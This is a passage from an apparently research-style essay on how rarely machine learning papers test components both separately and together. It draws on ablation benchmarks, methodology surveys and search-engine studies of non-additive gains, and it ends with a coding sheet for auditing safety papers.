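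The experiments closest to a crossed test combine an autoencoder variant with a later correction of its feature strengths. OpenAI's researchers kept the chosen features fixed and adjusted their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The adjustments tended to be upwards in standard autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the strengths, but showed no such tendency in TopK autoencoders. Google DeepMind's researchers, working with a small language model, rescaled the features of a finished standard autoencoder and compared it with a gated one. Rescaling improved the reconstruction, but the gated autoencoder was still better. Gated training therefore helps in some way besides correcting shrinkage, probably by finding better features, so a common cause need not explain everything a fix achieves, even when that cause is certain.

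## How often machine learning papers run the ablations this needs

To judge whether two published fixes address the same defect, a reader needs all four failure rates, ideally from several training runs. Partial figures exist for how many papers report any ablation and how many repeat runs with new seeds. No count has turned up for how many test each component both alone and within the full system, or how many test components in every combination, so the evidence on those two practices is indirect.

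### Papers that report any ablation

The nearest thing to a count is a by-product of *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), which tests how well AI models plan ablations, using papers' own ablations as the answer key. Abramovich and Chechik started with 203 papers, of which 165 came from earlier benchmarks on running or reproducing research code and 38 had won awards at computer vision conferences. They kept the 83 that had both an ablation study and public code.

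At least 41% of the 203 papers therefore reported an ablation. The true share is probably higher, because some of the rejected papers may have reported an ablation and lacked only the code. But award winners and papers with reusable code are not a typical sample. Also, an experiment counted only if it was called an ablation in the paper.

The 83 papers can't show how often machine learning papers run ablations, because all of them were chosen for having ablations. The same is true of the larger collection in *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 807 annotated papers on language processing and excludes any with fewer than two ablations. Knowing the size of the original pool wouldn't reveal what share of papers run ablations either, because the annotators also removed papers on unfamiliar topics and papers they considered poor. The collection also doesn't show how many ablations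 a paper usually has. It records an average of 1.9 per paper, although every paper had at least two, so the annotators must have recorded only some of the ablations.

Peer reviews cover far more papers but are harder to interpret. Abramovich and Chechik searched about 89,100 reviews of about 22,800 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. For 48% of the submissions, at least one review contained "ablat", the start of "ablation" and "ablate". A reviewer might use these words to praise an ablation, criticize it or ask for one, so the 48% doesn't measure how many papers included ablations.

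A language model then picked out the reviews that asked for a specific new ablation. That left 5,960 papers, or 26% of submissions. On a hand-checked sample, the model got the number of requests right 88% of the time. The share of papers that lacked an ablation a reviewer wanted is probably higher than 26%, because the model was told to ignore complaints that gave no specifics, such as "Lack of ablation study", and the search missed reviewers who asked for the same experiment in other words.

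### One component at a time

The 62 papers in AblationBench's main test average 3.7 ablations each, with a median of three. (The benchmark lists 230 ablations for all 83 papers, but that total matches 62 papers at 3.7 each.) Of the ablations, 41% remove a component and 59% modify one. These ablations normally start from the complete method, so they do not show what the component would achieve alone.

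The answer key can't be used to count crossed experiments. For each ablation, the annotators recorded the component, whether the paper removed, replaced or added it, any substitutes, and the measures reported. They did not record which other components were present. AbGen has a similar limit, because each of its tasks covers an ablation of one named component.

Krishnamachari's (2026) guide for researchers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, still defines ablation as removing or replacing one component at a time. He adds that most papers either leave out one component at a time or add them one after another. This is an experienced researcher's judgment rather than a count, but it is the most direct statement available about the second and third shares. He also warns that varying one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, and he recommends factorial designs for experiments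 with several factors, but he does not apply that advice to ablations. His ten minimum requirements for a defensible result include repeated runs but not crossed components.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, illustrates what ablation studies leave out. In one task, rated hard, an agent has to check an ablation study 18 hours before a submission deadline. The method in the invented paper has three components, which can be included or removed in eight combinations, and the paper reports accuracy for six of them.

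| Components present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| C | 0.679 |
| B | not reported |
| B and C | not reported |
| A | 0.780 |
| A and C | 0.856 |
| A and B | 0.902 |
| A, B and C | 0.981 |

The table is enough to compare A and C, which together gain 0.255, almost exactly the sum of their separate gains (0.179 and 0.078). A and B can't be compared this way because B never appears without A. If their gains add, B alone should reach about 0.72. But it might reach 0.85, in which case A would add only 0.05 and the two would overlap heavily.

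The invented paper nevertheless calls A the "primary driver" and says that removing it lowers accuracy across all configurations. The table has only two of the four comparisons needed to support that claim. Each figure is already an average over 25 seeds, and more runs of the same six combinations would not supply the other two comparisons.

### Repeated runs and error bars

More is known about how often researchers repeat their runs, though the best figures are old and cover experiments in general. The *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* asked authors at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. They typically reported four results per model on each task, and around half used a different seed for each run. Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied, and careful experimenters may have been more willing to answer.

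In the invented example, four training runs per cell are enough to detect a 15-point shortfall, but not one of 5 points.

In *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) screened all 679 abstracts from NeurIPS 2017 and assessed 121 papers that proposed a new method for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They checked whether each paper contained every step of an argument that its method works.

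| Step in the argument | Share of the 121 papers |
|---|---|
| Test on real data | 99% |
| Comparison with a leading method | 55% |
| Confidence intervals | 32% |
| Comparison with an uninformed guess | 9% |
| Formal statistical comparison between methods | 3% |

None of the papers with confidence intervals explained how the authors had calculated them. Király and colleagues did not ask about ablations, but testing whether two gains add up requires comparing one difference in performance with another. If only 3% of papers formally tested whether one method beat another, very few can have tested this.

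NeurIPS has since introduced a checklist on which authors state whether they report error bars or similar information. Counting the answers would be a misleading way to update these figures. The guidelines ask for error bars at least on the experiments that support a paper's main claims, so a paper can answer yes and still have none in its ablation table. A paper can also answer yes without reporting error bars anywhere. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a paper on reproducing research with AI agents, answers yes and then explains that it reports exact counts "rather than error bars", because its analysis involves no randomness. The explanation is reasonable, but a tally of checklist answers would wrongly count the paper as reporting error bars.

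I found no newer audit that looks specifically at ablation tables. Krishnamachari describes running ablations with a single seed in a single setting as a common failure. If he is right, the figures for whole papers overstate the quality of their ablations.

### Gains that did not accumulate in search engines

Research on search engines shows what can happen when a field tests each improvement against a weak baseline. Since the 1990s, the TREC evaluation programme has given research teams shared collections of documents and queries, so results from different years are comparable. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the search results.

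In a 2009 workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated results from 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend. On one collection, a free search system released in 2005 beat all but four of the results published after it. In a longer paper the same year, *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues traced part of the problem to weak baselines, the systems that papers use for comparison. Many of these baselines scored below the median of the original TREC entries.

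The stagnation was probably less complete than it looked. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the original graphs compared results from short queries with records set using much longer ones. When they compared short queries only with short queries, published results beat the record more than once on every collection, although the baselines were still weak.

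Researchers in this field call a gain "additive" if a technique that improves a weak system also improves a strong one. This standard is looser than the one used for the invented model, because a gain can shrink by half and still count as additive. When Armstrong and his co-authors switched common techniques on and off in one search engine, they found that the gains were additive on average but not always.

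Kharazmi and colleagues got a much worse result with newer techniques. They applied nine methods of *diversification*, which makes search results cover several meanings of a query, to 71 existing systems. One of the better methods significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak systems, 25 of the 42 medium ones and one of the ten strong ones. Several other methods made strong systems significantly worse.

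The strong systems could have shown this pattern because they had little room to improve, so the researchers checked. They reordered the same documents using the right answers, and scores were on average 24% higher than for the diversified lists, for strong systems as well as weak ones. The strong systems therefore had room to improve, although no real method has access to the right answers. They may already have used the information the new methods relied on, but the experiment did not test this.

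*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise for neural networks, using 109 papers with results on one TREC collection. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median entry from 2004. In 60%, even the best result was below that of RM3, a standard method that adds related words to the user's query, with its default settings.

They then added five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3. Only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. The paper that introduced DRMM had tested it on BM25, a basic formula for matching words, so we can assemble a rough version of all four cells.

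| | Without DRMM | With DRMM |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.255 | 0.279 |
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.303 | 0.315 |

Yang and colleagues describe DRMM's gain as additive because DRMM still improved on the strong baseline, but the gain halved, from 0.024 to 0.012. Had the full gain carried over, the last cell would be about 0.327. The two rows come from different papers with different software, so the shortfall is only suggestive, but it fits Yang and colleagues' remark that gains may fail to add when two techniques exploit the same signals.

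The other four models changed the score by between −0.004 and +0.002. They may overlap almost completely with RM3, or they may not have worked at all on this collection. Yang and colleagues consider the second explanation possible because the collection offers little training data for models that try to match meanings instead of words. Testing each model on plain BM25 in the same software would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published table doesn't include those results.

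Crossed experiments exist in this field where a run takes little compute. *Examining the Additivity of Top-k Query Processing Innovations* crossed four search algorithms with four ways of compressing data and every combination of four further optimizations, making 256 systems. The speed gains were mostly additive.

Testing a new safety fix on a model with no other safety training is like testing on BM25. The gain is real, but it does not show how much the fix would add to a model that a developer has already worked hard to correct.

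### Why crossing may be rare

The obvious explanation for skipping these ablations is limited compute, because testing components in combination takes many more training runs than leaving out one at a time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2019) strongly criticize papers that propose many changes without isolating which one helped, but accept that limited computing power can make ablations impractical.

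Limited compute doesn't fully explain why papers omit small crossed experiments. In AblationBench, each modification has 3.3 alternatives on average. If each alternative was a separate run, the average test paper ran about nine variants besides the full system. Testing every combination of three components, with each either present or removed, takes only seven. Many papers could probably have included a crossed experiment without adding runs, but they used the runs to compare several versions of the same component.

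Page limits are a weaker explanation. Testing every combination of three components takes a table of eight rows instead of four or five, and authors can put that table in an appendix. AblationBench's annotators looked for ablations in appendices too.

Reviewers can often get an ablation added by asking for it. Abramovich and Chechik checked 50 papers whose reviewers had requested a specific ablation, and in 41 of them the authors added the experiment. Their benchmark counts any request to remove, replace or alter a specific component, so we can't tell from its data how often reviewers ask for two components to be tested separately and together. Such requests would be the easiest way to make these tests more common, since a paper often needs only one more experimental condition.

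Publishing incentives discourage these ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt say peer review favors technical novelty, and that a paper with several proposed changes can give the impression of more work even when only one of them matters. A crossed experiment may undermine that impression by showing that the new component adds nothing to an old one. Armstrong and his co-authors faced the same problem with their public database of search results. They expected some researchers to avoid it because few new methods could compete with established systems and reviewers might reject the papers at once.

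### What AI research agents change

An agent can write the configuration files, start the runs and collect the results, which used to take a researcher's time, but it cannot reduce the compute a training run needs. Agents should therefore help most with fixes that change only prompts or activations, which need little compute.

Language models scored low on planning ablations in the 2026 revision of AblationBench. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations in the answer key, averaged over the tasks for authors and reviewers, and about a third of its proposals matched the key. On a small set of papers, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on a measure that combines these two rates, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

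The benchmark also measures a harder skill than crossing requires, because the model must guess which components the authors chose to test. Once someone has listed the components, a few lines of code can generate every combination. Models were noticeably better at proposing removals than modifications, and a basic crossed experiment needs only removals.

A better reason for caution is that AI judges can miss differences in quality that human experts see. In AbGen, human experts rated ablation plans by the best model at 4.11 out of 5 and plans by other experts at 4.80. An automated judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the two almost identical scores. The models in that 2025 test are old, but anyone who uses an AI judge to audit papers should first compare its answers with a person's on a sample of them.

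### A coding sheet for safety papers

An auditor can start counting without an agent by using the sheet below, which is for papers that combine two or more fixes for the same failure. The auditor should draw the papers at random from a defined set, such as one conference's safety papers from one year, and decide which are eligible before looking for ablations. Otherwise the audit will have the same selection problem as AbGen.

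| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| How many fixes for the same failure does the paper combine? | The number, *k* |
| Which combinations have results? | Each one as a code, such as 00, 10, 01 and 11 |
| How many pairs of fixes have all four cells, with every other fix held constant? | A number out of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 |
| Do those cells use the same prompts and the same measure of failure? | Yes, no or can't tell |
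| Is every cell clearly above the lowest rate the test can register? | Yes, no or can't tell |
| How many training runs does each cell have? | The number, recorded separately from the runs behind the headline result |
| What uncertainty does the paper report? | None, for single cells, or for the interaction |
| Does the paper name the scale on which gains should add? | Yes or no, and whether the authors chose it in advance |
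| Did every combination get equal tuning? | Yes, no or can't tell |
| Are results for individual prompts public? | Yes or no |
| What does the paper conclude about causes? | Shared, separate or no claim, with the sentence |

Three of the four shares follow from the codes in the second row, so those codes matter most. A paper reports an ablation if it tests any combination besides the original model and the full system. It tests a fix both alone and within the full system if the codes include the original model, that fix alone, all the fixes, and all the fixes but that one. It crosses components if, for at least one pair, it tests neither component, each without the other, and both together.

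Two earlier examples show how the third row works. The safety pretraining study by Maini and colleagues made four additions to its training data in a single sequence, so it has five combinations and scores zero out of six pairs. The invented paper with the missing cells scores two out of three, because only the pair A and B lacks a complete set.

Király and colleagues have a good procedure for filling in the sheet. Two randomly chosen reviewers coded each paper independently, and a third read it if they disagreed on any item. The three could not reach a consensus on two of 123 papers, and the totals exclude those two. An auditor should measure agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. If only 3% of papers cross components, two coders who always answer "no" without reading the papers will agree completely and be right about 97% of them.

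An audit of 100 randomly chosen papers would be enough for a useful estimate. If 10 of them crossed their fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 6% to 17%. If none did, the true share would probably be below 4%.
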